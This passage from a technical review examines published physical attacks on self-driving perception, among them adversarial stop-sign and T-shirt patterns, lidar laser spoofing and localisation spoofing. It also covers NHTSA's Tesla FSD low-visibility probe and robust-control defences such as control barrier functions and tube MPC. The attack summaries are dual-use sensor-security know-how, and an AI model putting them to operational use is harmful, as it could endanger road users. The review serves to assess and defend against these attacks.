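With YOLOv5, the car ran the line in all ten runs at 35 mph but in only one of ten at 25 mph, and that was after the researchers had tuned the pattern further. A slower car can still stop when it is about 10 m from the sign, where the attacks generally worked less well. The overall miss rate for YOLOv5 had risen only from 41 to 62 per cent, below the 71.2 per cent that had caused no violations with YOLOv2. The average miss rate over all distances is therefore a poor guide to whether the car will stop.

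The original result of zero violations also depends on how hard the car can brake. When the researchers limited braking to 3.4 m/s², the stopping distance at 35 mph grew from about 20 m to 36 m, and the sign is much easier to hide at that distance. The original YOLOv5 attack, which caused no violations with braking at 6 m/s², then caused them in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50 per cent with those of Autoware, another open-source system.

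The result does not carry over to pedestrians either. Wang and colleagues tested a published pattern, printed on a T-shirt, that hides its wearer from a detector. The original pattern led to collisions in about 47 per cent of simulated runs, and a redesigned version did so in 82 per cent. Their table does not include results for an unattacked car, so the detector's own weakness may account for some of these collisions, particularly with YOLOv2. Even so, the paper's claim that earlier attacks had no system-level effect holds only for stop signs.

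The method also calls for caution because the car drove only in simulation, the attacker knew the detector's internal workings, and ten runs is a small sample. If the true violation rate were 26 per cent, all ten runs would be free of violations about one time in twenty.

The simulation deletes detections independently, which is its most doubtful step. If a detector misses 10 per cent of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of six in a row is one in a million. But if all the misses occur because low sun hides the sign throughout one approach in ten, the average miss rate is still 10 per cent, and the car drives past the line without stopping on one approach in ten. The simulation therefore probably understates the danger of a weak attack.

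A car also has time to correct a misread stop sign, because the sign stands still and stays in view for seconds. It may have less time in the lane change that Kim and colleagues study. The car could start the manoeuvre if a gap looks large enough for just one second, although a planner that keeps checking might still abandon it.

### How errors fade or grow between modules

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. They drew a *system error propagation graph* for each attack. Its nodes are the attack, the errors it causes in successive modules, and the physical consequence, such as hard braking. Each link has conditions that must hold for an error to pass along it.

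The conditions are properties of the error, including how precisely the attacker controls it, how steadily it persists from frame to frame, and how close to the vehicle it appears. An attack that works in fewer than 90 per cent of frames cannot rate as highly continuous. Tracking can raise that rating, because a tracker fills in missing frames. An error must appear close to the vehicle to cause hard braking or a collision.

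Zhang and colleagues illustrate both paths with a false vehicle that an attacker creates by shining a laser at a lidar. On the direct path, the false vehicle appears within about 5 m and the car brakes. Faking a vehicle that close is difficult against modern lidars, because the attacker must imitate the dense cloud of points that a real one would return. On the other path, the false vehicle appears at medium range and moves. The tracker gives it a speed, the prediction software projects its motion forward, and the planner brakes for the predicted conflict.

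A small error in a car's detected position can become a much larger error in its predicted path. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker makes a false car appear in the next lane and shifts it toward the victim's lane by 0.1 m per frame, at ten frames a second. After half a second, the false car has moved 0.5 m and is still in its own lane, but the tracker estimates its sideways speed at 1 m/s. If the prediction software extends that motion for another three seconds, it places the car 3.5 m from where it started, in the middle of the victim's lane.

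From their graphs, Zhang and colleagues draw eight findings. Six of them describe obstacles to an attacker:

- *Sensor fusion.* An object that the attacker erases from the lidar data may still appear in the camera image. But only 4 of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation had been tested against combined sensors, so the size of this obstacle is largely unknown.
- *Precision.* Weather, lighting and ignorance of the victim's software make the actual error differ from the intended one.
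- *Continuity.* Trackers and filters correct brief faults. In one of the reviewed studies, it was much harder to sustain a prediction error over six frames than to cause it in one.
- *Distance.* Only an error near the vehicle's path forces an immediate response, and nearby objects are the hardest to fake or hide.
- *Real software.* Test pipelines often lack the safeguards of a full driving system. One published attack relies on prediction software forecasting that a parked car will move, but Apollo does not forecast the motion of stationary objects.
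- *Scenario.* A misread sign, a delayed detection or a wrong forecast causes harm only in particular scenes. A missing stop sign, for example, matters only at a junction where the car has no map that marks it.

Tracking and prediction can also enlarge a detection error, as in the false-vehicle example, if the attacker can control that error precisely and sustain it. Localisation errors spread widely because the car uses its own estimated position to place every other object on the map.

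Zhang and colleagues tested some of these paths on recorded drives. An error of less than 1 m in the car's estimate of its own position made the prediction software forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. In another test, a one-second delay in the lidar data made a detector that combines lidar and cameras miss a vehicle 10 m ahead. Combining sensors can therefore create a new weakness, because the detector depends on both data streams arriving together. These were selected demonstrations, and no vehicle used the results to drive.

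The graphs are expert judgements. Two specialists drew each one independently and then settled their differences. Fifteen researchers later checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90 per cent rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each measure of correctness, but only 53 per cent approved of how they handled uncertainty. A graph of this kind can show that an error could reach the brakes and under what conditions, but it doesn't estimate how often that would happen.

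The review also assumes a conventional chain of modules and leaves out systems that drive directly from sensor data. It excludes attacks over vehicle networks, including the falsified radio messages that concern Kim and colleagues.

### Tests with real lasers and printed signs

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) aimed a laser at a real lidar and could reliably add 60 false points to its output, within a horizontal angle of only 8 degrees. Apollo's detector reported no obstacle for any of the simple shapes they tried. When they used full knowledge of the detector to arrange the points, about 75 per cent of attempts produced a false vehicle just ahead. They measured that rate by adding the points to 300 frames from a recorded drive.

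Cao and colleagues then fed a sequence of altered frames to Apollo's simulator, and the car's speed fell from 43 km/h to zero within a second. That requires a deceleration of about 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can produce. The simulator had no vehicle physics and moved the car exactly as the planner specified. At a more realistic 8 m/s², the stop would take 1.5 seconds and about 9 m. The test is good evidence that a false object can change the planner's decision, but it does not show how a real car would have moved. They also acknowledged that they had not shown that an attacker could keep a laser aimed at a moving car's lidar.

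In a second scenario, a car waiting at a red light did not move after the light turned green. This is easier for the attacker, who has a stationary target and plenty of time. The harm is also different, since the stopped car blocks the junction but does not hit anything.

Aiming has since become easier. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) used a device that finds a lidar with an infrared camera and tracks it with a motorised turntable, outdoors and at up to 50 m. They also cite a later laser attack that can erase nearly all the points across 80 degrees, ten times the width Cao's team could cover.

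Many automated vehicles work out their position (localisation) by matching each lidar scan to a map or to earlier scans, and false or missing points can spoil the match. To test this, the team attacked a lidar on a moving ground robot and recorded errors of 2.8 to 8.4 m in its estimated position, across three matching algorithms and two types of attack. They cite work showing that a car needs to drift only 0.29 m on a local road, or 0.74 m on a motorway, to touch the lane line.

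These errors are large, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The vehicle relied on lidar alone, the attacker knew its route, and the researchers limited the lidar's range to 50 m. In simulation, errors mostly stayed below half a metre where there were buildings on all sides, but grew to several metres in open places where the useful features lay in one direction. The researchers measured the error in the estimated position, not how far the vehicle left its lane. A controller that acted on a false sideways shift would steer the other way to correct it, but this test did not include that step.

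Adding false points did more damage than removing real ones in simulation, but removal worked better in the physical test on a real lidar. The attack equipment could fill only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers with false points. A ranking of attacks by simulated effect may therefore be a poor guide to which is most dangerous in practice.

Nagata and colleagues suggested in 2025 that adding inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, might protect localisation. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) casts some doubt on that. It reports attacks on three algorithms, two of which combine lidar with inertial measurements, in places with plenty of buildings and other features. An attack counted as successful if it caused an error of at least 3 m. In simulation, a fixed false wall succeeded 22.8 per cent of the time, and a new attack with moving false points 87.2 per cent.

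In an indoor test with a real laser, the success rate was close to 100 per cent. That figure comes from running each algorithm 100 times on the recorded data with different random settings, so it shows that the software fails consistently once the data is corrupt, not that a hundred separate attacks would succeed. The lidar was a Velodyne VLP-16, the model that Cao's team used in 2019, and newer lidars that vary the timing of their pulses may resist the attack. The laser design came from a 2025 paper by Suzuki and colleagues on attacking vehicles at high speed and long distance, so the equipment is no longer limited to slow targets. However, the sensors in this test sat on a robot-like rig, and the localisation results have yet to be repeated on a car at road speed.

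Inertial sensors did help when the researchers used them as a separate check. Comparing the lidar-based position with an independent inertial estimate detected 97 per cent of the simulated attacks, with few false alarms. The earlier lidar and radar example showed the same difference between averaging sensors and comparing them.

Attacks on commercial systems have had more mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs in real driving conditions. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reported the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial systems. Some published attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems, but overall success rates were much lower than the academic results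 had suggested.

One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly remember where they have seen a sign. Suppose a car has 40 frames in which to read a sign, an attack hides it in 95 per cent of them, and a single reading is enough to register it. If the frames are independent, the sign stays hidden throughout with a probability of

$$0.95^{40}\approx 0.13.$$

Memory protects against missing signs, but it can make false ones more persistent. An attack that creates a false sign in only 5 per cent of frames would register at least once with a probability of 0.87, and the system would then remember the sign. Real systems probably require more than one reading, which would make both kinds of attack harder to assess.

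In these tests, an attack succeeds if the recognition system as a whole misses a real sign or reports a false one. Whether the car then speeds or brakes depends on what the manufacturer lets the system control.

### Faults on the road without an attacker

Ordinary faults happen to production cars in traffic, so they provide evidence that laboratory tests cannot. The most relevant case is the investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and requires a driver to supervise it.

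NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024, after a Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The agency had three other crash reports at the time. NHTSA wanted to know whether the system could cope with sun glare, fog and airborne dust, and whether it warned drivers in time when it could not.

In March 2026 the agency moved the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that this step means the agency has found enough to suggest that the safety problem may be real and significant. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents. In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that the system either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or warned the driver only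 just before impact. In each crash, FSD also "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path", according to the agency, quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Tesla had updated the software that detects impaired cameras, but the update would have affected only three of the nine incidents.

The case was still open in July 2026. On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information and asked for answers by 12 August, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying a report by the website Electrek. One request was for material related to an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us". An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall.

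If NHTSA's account is right, a loss of perception can propagate through a mass-produced system and end in a crash. The account is also relevant to the weakest assumption in the stop-sign experiment, that frames are lost independently. Glare and fog violate this assumption because they can blind a camera for seconds at a time, long enough for a tracker to drop a vehicle or never register it.

But the investigation provides little evidence of how often this happens. NHTSA selected these cases because they ended in crashes, and it has published no figure for how often the cars drove through glare without trouble. It also believes that Tesla's data limitations may have led to under-reporting. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the case page were fully redacted or contained redaction requests, so outsiders cannot check where in the software each failure began. In every case,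 a supervising driver also failed to prevent the crash.

None of the nine incidents is known to involve an attacker, so they cannot show that someone could cause such a failure on purpose. They involve undetected vehicles, so they also cannot show whether a false vehicle or a false gap would change what the car does. They do suggest that an attacker may be able to wait for conditions that already bring the system close to failing, such as low sun on a particular stretch of road.

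### What would settle the question

A convincing test would use a production vehicle with all its sensors and normal software on a closed track. Researchers would create the false observation physically, with a laser or a printed object, and repeat each run without the attack. They would report how the car responded, including how close it came to other objects, how hard it braked and whether it left its lane. They would need to sample the scenes from ordinary driving, because scenes chosen for their vulnerability show only that harm is possible.

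To show with 95 per cent confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, such a test would need about 300 independent runs without a single success, far more than ten. Changing only the software's random settings would not make the runs independent. The attacker would also have to know about the defences and adapt to them, since the stop-sign results changed completely once researchers designed the attack around the whole system.

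To decide how much the planner should change, researchers would also need to record the perceived state at the planner's input and compare it with the true state. This would show which kinds of errors survive perception and how long they last. Researchers could then replay those errors to different planners in a closed-loop simulator and see whether any drove more safely.

A planner can allow for a misjudged gap by keeping extra distance, but this does not work for a vehicle that is missing from the perceived state. The stop-sign attacks and the Tesla crashes both involve missing objects, and the localisation attacks cause errors of several metres in the vehicle's own position. None of the tests described here measured a moderate, steady error in the gap to another car, which is the error a more cautious planner would help with most.

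## The case for bounding the error and controlling for every state within the bound

Extra following distance can compensate for a gap reading that is wrong by a few metres, if the designers know how wrong the reading could be. Control theorists have generalised this idea into a controller that considers every state consistent with the sensor readings and takes an action that is safe in all of them. For example, the controller brakes if a reported gap of 30.5 m could really be 27 m and 27 m would be too close.

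### Replacing the estimate with a set

The idea predates automated driving. *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* (2023) traces minimax control, which minimises the worst possible outcome, to Witsenhausen's 1966 doctoral thesis. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (1971), Bertsekas and Rhodes contrast it with certainty equivalence. Instead of assigning probabilities, they assume only that each disturbance $w_t$ lies in a known bounded set $W$ and each measurement error $v_t$ in a known bounded set $V$. The controller must keep the state inside a "target tube", a set of acceptable states for each moment, for all disturbances and measurement errors in those sets.

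Bertsekas and Rhodes treat nature as an adversary that chooses each disturbance after seeing the controller's last move. This model describes an attacker better than Gaussian noise does.

If the controller can measure the state exactly, the safe starting states can be calculated backwards from the final step. Suppose the final gap must be at least 10 m, and the lead car's unpredictable movement can reduce it by up to 0.5 m in one step. The gap before that movement must then be at least 10.5 m, so the acceptable states one step earlier are those from which some permitted braking leaves a gap of at least 10.5 m. Repeating the calculation for each earlier step gives every starting state from which the controller can guarantee safety. The RSS safe-distance formula applies similar worst-case reasoning to the lead car's braking.

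To allow for measurement errors, the controller keeps a set $S_t$ of possible states and updates it in two steps. It first moves every state in the set forward, allowing for every possible disturbance:

$$S^-_{t+1}=\{Ax+Bu_t+w : x\in S_t,\ w\in W\}.$$

It then removes the states that the next measurement rules out:

$$S_{t+1}=S^-_{t+1}\cap\{x : y_{t+1}-Cx\in V\}.$$

Suppose the true gap is 27 m, the measurement error is at most 3.5 m, and the relative speed is between −2 and 2 m/s. A reading of 30.5 m means that the gap is between 27 and 34 m, so a tenth of a second later it must be between 26.8 and 34.2 m. If the attacker now makes the sensor read 23.5 m, the gap must also be between 20 and 27 m, which leaves only 26.8 to 27 m. The attacker has revealed the true gap to within 20 cm by jumping from one end of the perturbation budget to the other.

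When the offset is constant, every reading of 30.5 m is consistent with the same range of gaps, so the set stays 7 m wide however many readings arrive. A Kalman filter would give a much more precise estimate, but it would be wrong, whereas the set still contains the true gap. If the set ever becomes empty, either the error bound or the model of the cars' motion is wrong.

### What the controller has to remember

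A controller could base each action on every measurement and action so far, but that record grows without limit. In a paper on state estimation, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) point out that the set of possible states summarises everything the measurements reveal about the current state. If two records lead to the same set, the same futures are possible after both, so a controller designed only for future safety can treat them the same way.

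*Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1973) identifies conditions under which the optimal controller splits into an estimator and an actuator. This resembles the separation principle, but the estimator may have to pass on a set of possible states instead of the single best guess that a Kalman filter provides. The split makes the controller easier to compute only for a limited class of problems.

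The set of possible states is enough for collision avoidance, because a controller that has kept every possible state safe so far only has to prevent future collisions. The set is not always enough when costs add up over time, as Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2023) explain in *On Robust Control of Partially Observed Uncertain Systems with Additive Costs*. Suppose the car is either in state A, having already incurred a cost of 10, or in state B, having incurred a cost of 2. One action would add 1 in A or 6 in B, and another would add 4 in A or 3 in B. The second action has the lower worst-case future cost, 4 against 6, but the first has the lower worst-case total, 11 against 14, so the first is the right choice. A controller minimising the worst-case total cost must therefore store, for each possible state, the largest cost the car could have incurred in reaching it.

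Exact sets can also have complicated shapes. The estimation paper by Bertsekas and Rhodes uses ellipsoids, which can be described by just a centre and a matrix. If the errors share a single limit on their total energy over the whole run, the set of possible states is exactly an ellipsoid, and its centre follows the equations of a Kalman filter. The best guess is then the same as in ordinary control, but the controller uses the uncertainty around it differently. If each error has its own limit at each moment, which is closer to a perturbation budget, the ellipsoid is only an outer approximation that includes some impossible states, so the controller is more cautious than it needs to be.

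### The margin in metres

For the safe-distance rule, checking every state in the set is easy. The required gap rises as the lead car gets slower, so the worst case is the shortest possible gap combined with the lowest possible lead speed. With $\hat{s}$ for the reported gap, $\hat{v}_f$ for the reported speed of the lead car, and $\epsilon_s$ and $\epsilon_v$ for the largest errors, the rule becomes

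$$\hat{s}\ \ge\ d_{\min}(v_r,\ \hat{v}_f-\epsilon_v)+\epsilon_s .$$

In the earlier RSS example, with both cars at 25 m/s, a possible gap error of 3.5 m raises the required reported gap from 30.0 m to 33.5 m. The reading of 30.5 m that led to a collision at 6 m/s now fails the check, so the car brakes.

Now suppose the reported gap is correct but the reported lead speed could be 2 m/s too high. The lead car may be travelling at only 23 m/s, in which case it stops in 33.1 m instead of 39.1 m, and the required gap rises by 6 m to 36.0 m. If both errors are possible at once, the reported gap must be at least 39.5 m.

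An error in the measured gap changes the safety margin by the same distance at any speed. An error in the lead car's speed has a larger effect the faster that car is going, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. For small errors, each 1 m/s of error changes the required gap by about $v_f/a_{\max,\text{brake}}$, which is 3.1 m at 25 m/s and 4.4 m at 35 m/s. At these speeds, an error of under 5 per cent in the lead car's speed therefore has as large an effect as the 3.5 m gap error.

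A single attack may cause both errors. In the earlier lidar example, the slowly growing offset also made the tracker overstate the lead car's speed by 0.5 m/s. When the offset reaches 3.5 m, the car needs about 5.1 m of extra distance, so a margin that allows only for the gap error is about 1.5 m too small.

The effect is even larger for the car behind in a lane change. In the MOBIL example, a follower approaching at 28 m/s needed a gap of 37.7 m. If its true speed could be 29 m/s, the same safety condition requires 44.2 m, or 47.7 m with the gap error included. Margins this large use up road capacity and rule out many ordinary lane changes. They also depend on someone having shown that the errors cannot be larger.

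### Control barrier functions

The margin calculation gives a safe distance but not how hard the car should brake as it approaches that distance. A *control barrier function* provides a limit on the control input at every moment. It is a function $h(x)$ of the state that is non-negative where the system is safe and negative where it is not. For a system whose motion is $\dot{x}=f(x)+g(x)u$, the rate of change of $h$ is

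$$\dot{h}=L_fh(x)+L_gh(x)\,u ,$$

where $L_fh$ is the change that happens without any control input and $L_gh$ is the effect of each unit of input. The controller may use only inputs that satisfy

$$L_fh(x)+L_gh(x)\,u\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. $h$ may fall quickly well inside the safe region, but the limit tightens as $h$ shrinks, and at the boundary $h$ must not fall at all. A system that starts safe and always satisfies the condition therefore stays safe. $h$ is a control barrier function only if every safe state has an input that satisfies the condition.

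The usual way to apply this is as a *safety filter*, a last check on the input an ordinary controller proposes. If the input violates the safety condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest input that satisfies the condition. Otherwise, the filter leaves it unchanged.

As a simple example, let the rule for a following car be a gap of at least 2 m plus the distance it travels in one second, so that $h=s-v_r-2$. Let $u$ be the car's acceleration and let $\alpha(h)=0.5h$. The condition becomes

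$$u\ \le\ v_f-v_r+0.5\,(s-v_r-2).$$

With both cars at 25 m/s and a true gap of 27 m, $h$ is zero and the filter allows no acceleration. If the reported gap is 30.5 m, the filter calculates $h=3.5$ and allows acceleration of 1.75 m/s², even though the car is already at the edge of the safe region. The safety filter does not protect the car here because it uses the same false gap as the planner.

### Allowing for measurement error

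Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, modify the condition so that it holds for every state the measurement allows. Let $\hat{x}$ be the estimate computed from a measurement $y$, and let $\epsilon(y)$ be the largest possible distance between $\hat{x}$ and the true state. The input must then satisfy

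$$L_fh(x)+L_gh(x)\,u+\alpha(h(x))\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x-\hat{x}\|\le\epsilon(y).$$

There are infinitely many such states, so the controller cannot check them one by one. Dean and colleagues use *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how much a function's value can change per unit of change in the state. The constants for $L_fh$, $L_gh$ and $\alpha(h)$ are $\ell_f$, $\ell_g$ and $\ell_\alpha$. Moving from the estimate to the true state can lower the first term by at most $\epsilon\ell_f$ and the last by at most $\epsilon\ell_\alpha$. It can lower the middle term by at most $\epsilon\ell_g\|u\|$, because $L_gh$ multiplies the input $u$.

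Subtracting all three gives a condition that uses only the estimate:

$$L_fh(\hat{x})+L_gh(\hat{x})\,u-\epsilon(y)\left(\ell_f+\ell_\alpha+\ell_g\|u\|\right)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(\hat{x})).$$

A barrier function for which some input always satisfies the strict form of this inequality is a *measurement-robust control barrier function*. The filter then solves

$$\min_u\ \tfrac12\|u-k_d(\hat{x})\|^2\quad\text{subject to the inequality above},$$

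where $k_d(\hat{x})$ is the input that the ordinary controller proposes. The problem is convex, of a type called a second-order cone program, and standard software can solve it while the system runs. When $\epsilon$ is zero, it reduces to the original filter.

The term with $\|u\|$ is there because a stronger action can have a less certain effect. In the following-distance example this term is zero, because 1 m/s² of braking always has the same effect on $h$. If $h$ contained the car's own braking distance, $v_r^2/(2b)$, the rate of change of $h$ would include $-v_ru/b$, so the benefit of braking would depend on the car's speed. If that speed could be wrong by 1 m/s and $b$ were 6 m/s², braking at 6 m/s² would leave the rate of change of $h$ uncertain by 1 m/s from this term alone.

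If $\epsilon\ell_g$ is larger than the effect of the input, a larger input adds at least as much uncertainty as safety. The inequality then has a solution only if the system is safe without any input. Dean and colleagues note that engineers often add a penalised slack variable, which lets the filter violate the inequality slightly when it has no solution. They acknowledge that the relaxed controller may not keep the system safe.

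Using Lipschitz constants can also make the controller much too cautious. Suppose the gap in the earlier example could be wrong by 3.5 m and the lead speed by 2 m/s, with the car's own speed exact. When the reported gap is 30.5 m and both reported speeds are 25 m/s, the worst true state is a gap of 27 m and a lead speed of 23 m/s. Putting these into the original condition requires braking at 2 m/s². The general formula first combines the errors into a single distance, $\sqrt{3.5^2+2^2}\approx4.0$, mixing metres with metres per second. The relevant constants are $\ell_f=1$ and $\ell_\alpha=0.5$, which gives

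$$u\ \le\ 1.75-4.03\times1.5\approx-4.3\ \text{m/s}^2 .$$

That is more than twice the braking the car needs. A car-following rule is simple enough for an engineer to check the worst state directly, and the engineer could also rescale the variables. The general formula is more useful where the worst state is hard to find.

### The Segway tests

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that falls over unless its controller keeps adjusting. The safety rule limited the pitch angle and how fast it could change. In the first test, the researchers subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured pitch angle. From the same starting point, the standard filter let the machine leave the safe region, while the measurement-robust filter, designed for an error of up to 0.2, kept it inside.

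In the second test, a learned model estimated the machine's position and pitch from a simulated camera running at 15 frames a second. The researchers trained the model on 800 images with deliberately noisy labels. The standard filter failed again, while the robust one kept the machine safe. However, the estimation error during the robust run reached 0.201, slightly more than the 0.2 the filter allowed for, so the guarantee did not strictly cover that run.

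The constant offset is a useful test because averaging cannot remove it. But keeping a Segway near one upright position is simpler than driving a car in traffic, where the controller must also estimate the speed and intentions of other vehicles. The theorem assumes that a single measurement determines the whole state, but a single camera image does not directly give the speed of the car ahead. The theorem also sets no limit on the control input, whereas tyre grip limits a car's braking. The researchers estimated the Lipschitz constants by sampling points on a grid around the upright position, which could miss a steeper change between points or outside the grid and make the safety margin too small.

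*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) later tested the approach on a physical Segway that estimated its state with an onboard stereo camera. The paper combined the approach with *backup sets*, regions where a known fallback controller can keep the system safe. A state counts as safe if that controller can bring the system from there to the backup set without violating the safety constraints on the way. For a car, the backup set might be the states in which it is stationary and out of traffic. The experiment shows that the method can work on real hardware with a real camera, though a Segway is much simpler than a car.

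In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) propose a different robust barrier function, tested in simulation, that can be designed without knowing the size of the error in advance. This would remove a practical obstacle, but it cannot make a car safe against every error. If an attacker can make every gap look like 60 m, the reported gap cannot be used to decide when to brake. Designers would still need to know the bound on the error to work out how far the car may end up from the safe region.

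### Planning inside a tube

A barrier-function filter uses only the present rate of change. At each step, *model predictive control* instead predicts the motion over the next few seconds, chooses the best sequence of inputs that satisfies the constraints, applies the first input and plans again. False measurements can make both the starting point and the prediction wrong.

Tube-based control surrounds the plan with a region, the tube, that contains every path the system could take. Bertsekas and Rhodes developed much of this approach in 1971. For imperfect measurements, they shrink the target tube by the size of the estimation error, then keep the estimate inside the smaller tube. They prove that this is sufficient for safety. The method may fail where a better one would succeed, because the ellipsoids it uses are too large and it ignores some of the information about the error in past measurements.

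*A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme* (2019) sets out the modern version for linear systems. It uses three versions of the state: the true state $x$, the estimate $\hat{x}$, and a *nominal* state $\bar{x}$, which follows the plan exactly in a model without disturbances. The estimation error is $\hat{e}=x-\hat{x}$ and the control error is $d=\hat{x}-\bar{x}$, so the total distance from the plan is $\hat{e}+d$. With a correction gain $L$ in the estimator and a feedback gain $K$ in the controller, the errors develop as

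$$\hat{e}_{t+1}=(A-LC)\hat{e}_t+w_t-Lv_t,$$

$$d_{t+1}=(A+BK)d_t+L(C\hat{e}_t+v_t).$$

The gains must be chosen so that the two errors would shrink if there were no disturbances or measurement errors. If the disturbances and measurement errors also have known limits, the designers can compute a set that the two errors never leave once they are inside it. This set determines the size of the tube.

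For a simplified example, let the state be the gap alone and let the controller change it directly at each 0.1 s step, so that $A=B=C=1$. The measured gap may be wrong by 3.5 m, and the lead car may move up to 0.2 m more or less than predicted in each step. With $L=0.5$, the estimation error never exceeds

$$\frac{0.2+0.5\times3.5}{0.5}=3.9\ \text{m},$$

provided it starts within that limit. With $K=-0.5$, the control error can reach 7.4 m, so adding the two worst cases would give a tube 11.3 m either side of the plan. But the worst cases cannot happen together, because the controller is reacting to the same estimation error that contributes to the total. Calculating the combined error directly gives at most 4.3 m.

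The next step is to tighten the constraints. If the true gap must be at least 30.0 m, the nominal plan must keep at least 34.3 m. The planner then optimises the nominal path as if there were no uncertainty. Once it has a plan, the car applies the planned input $\bar{u}$ plus a correction for any deviation:

$$u_t=\bar{u}_t+K(\hat{x}_t-\bar{x}_t).$$

Without the feedback correction, the lead car's unpredicted movement alone could add as much as 10 m of error over a five-second plan. *Model predictive control for linear uncertain systems using integral quadratic constraints* (2021) describes this feedback as the key to keeping the tube small.

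Later versions relax some of the assumptions. *Robust output feedback model predictive control using online estimation bounds* (2021) extends the method to nonlinear systems, with error bounds that the controller computes as it runs. It guarantees *recursive feasibility*, which means that if a safe plan exists now, one will exist at the next step. A simplified form needs about as much computation as ordinary model predictive control with an estimator. *Output-feedback model predictive control under dynamic uncertainties using integral quadratic constraints* (2025) allows for parts of the system that the model describes poorly, but still requires a bound on the initial estimation error. If an attack is already under way when the controller starts, a bound taken from the sensor's normal specifications would be too small.

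Tightening the constraints must also leave some permissible states. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026), which also allows for errors in the model's parameters, has to assume that some remain at the start after subtracting the worst-case uncertainty. In heavy traffic, a car that needs a gap of 34.3 m ahead and a similar one behind may have no permissible position.

### A cruise controller under a false radio command

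*Resilient Interval Observer-Based Control for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under FDI Attack* (Ansari Bonab, Gedefaw and Khajenejad, 2026) applies set-valued estimation to an attack on *cooperative adaptive cruise control*. In this system, a following car uses its own radar measurements and the leader's control command, which it receives by radio. The command lets it react before the leader's speed has changed much, so the cars can drive closer together. In the attack, called *false data injection*, an attacker adds a false amount to the command the leader transmits.

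The defence has two main parts. A neural network uses the spacing error to estimate the false amount in the received command, and the controller subtracts that amount. An *interval observer* calculates upper and lower limits for the leader's position, and the controller uses their midpoint.

Ansari Bonab and colleagues assume that all cars have the same dynamics. Disturbances and measurement noise must have known limits, and the leader's initial position must lie in a known interval. The false signal must be bounded and change smoothly, and the desired spacing and its first two derivatives must be bounded. Under these assumptions, they prove that the spacing error eventually stays within some limit. They do not show that this limit is smaller than the desired gap of 5 m, so the theorem does not rule out a collision.

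The tests were simulations in MATLAB/Simulink. After 30 seconds, the attacker added 0.5 to the transmitted command, equivalent in the model to the leader accelerating by an extra 3.3 m/s². A follower with no attack estimation lost its spacing and collided. With the defence, the root-mean-square error between the actual and desired distance was 0.20 without measurement noise and 0.24 with it, presumably in metres. An earlier controller using a single estimate did slightly better without noise, at 0.14. The paper gives no figures for the earlier controller with noise, so it does not establish that the interval observer performs better under noise, the condition it was designed for. The sudden change in the false command also violates the assumption that the attack signal is smooth.

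The root-mean-square error of the leader's estimated position rose from 2.8 without noise to 65.3 with noise. The paper attributes the increase to the noise, but its equations suggest that the attack caused much of it. The observer uses the falsified command to predict the leader's speed, then adds up the speed over time to find the position. With the published settings for the noisy test, a false command of 0.5 shifts the speed estimate by about 1.8 m/s, while the interval allows only about 0.03 m/s on either side for noise and disturbances. The true speed therefore soon falls outside the interval, and the position estimate drifts by about 1.8 m every second. With the settings for the test without noise, the command barely affects the observer's speed estimate, which fits the much smaller error there.

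The proof that the interval contains the leader's state applies to a leader that obeys the falsified command, but the real leader obeys the original one. It is also hard to see how a controller could keep a 5 m gap so accurately while relying on a position estimate wrong by tens of metres. The simulated controller may have taken the distance from another source, such as the radar, but the paper does not explain this.

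Controlling for every possible state would require the observer to include the largest possible false command in its limits, and the controller to use the leader's nearest possible position instead of the midpoint of the interval. If the observer used only speed measurements, a possible speed error of 1.8 m/s would move that nearest position 18 m closer to the follower after ten seconds. A direct radar measurement of the gap would stop the interval from growing, unless the attacker could falsify that too.

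## The case for training the driving policy against an adversary

Controlling for every possible state works best when someone can calculate the worst case. That is practical when one car follows another, but much harder for a lane change or a left turn across oncoming traffic, where the outcome depends on how several drivers react over several seconds. Some machine-learning researchers therefore train the driving software in a simulator while a simulated attacker falsifies its observations. The designers still have to choose a perturbation budget, which limits how much the attacker can change the observations, but a program searches for the worst attack within that limit.

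### Learning from rewards

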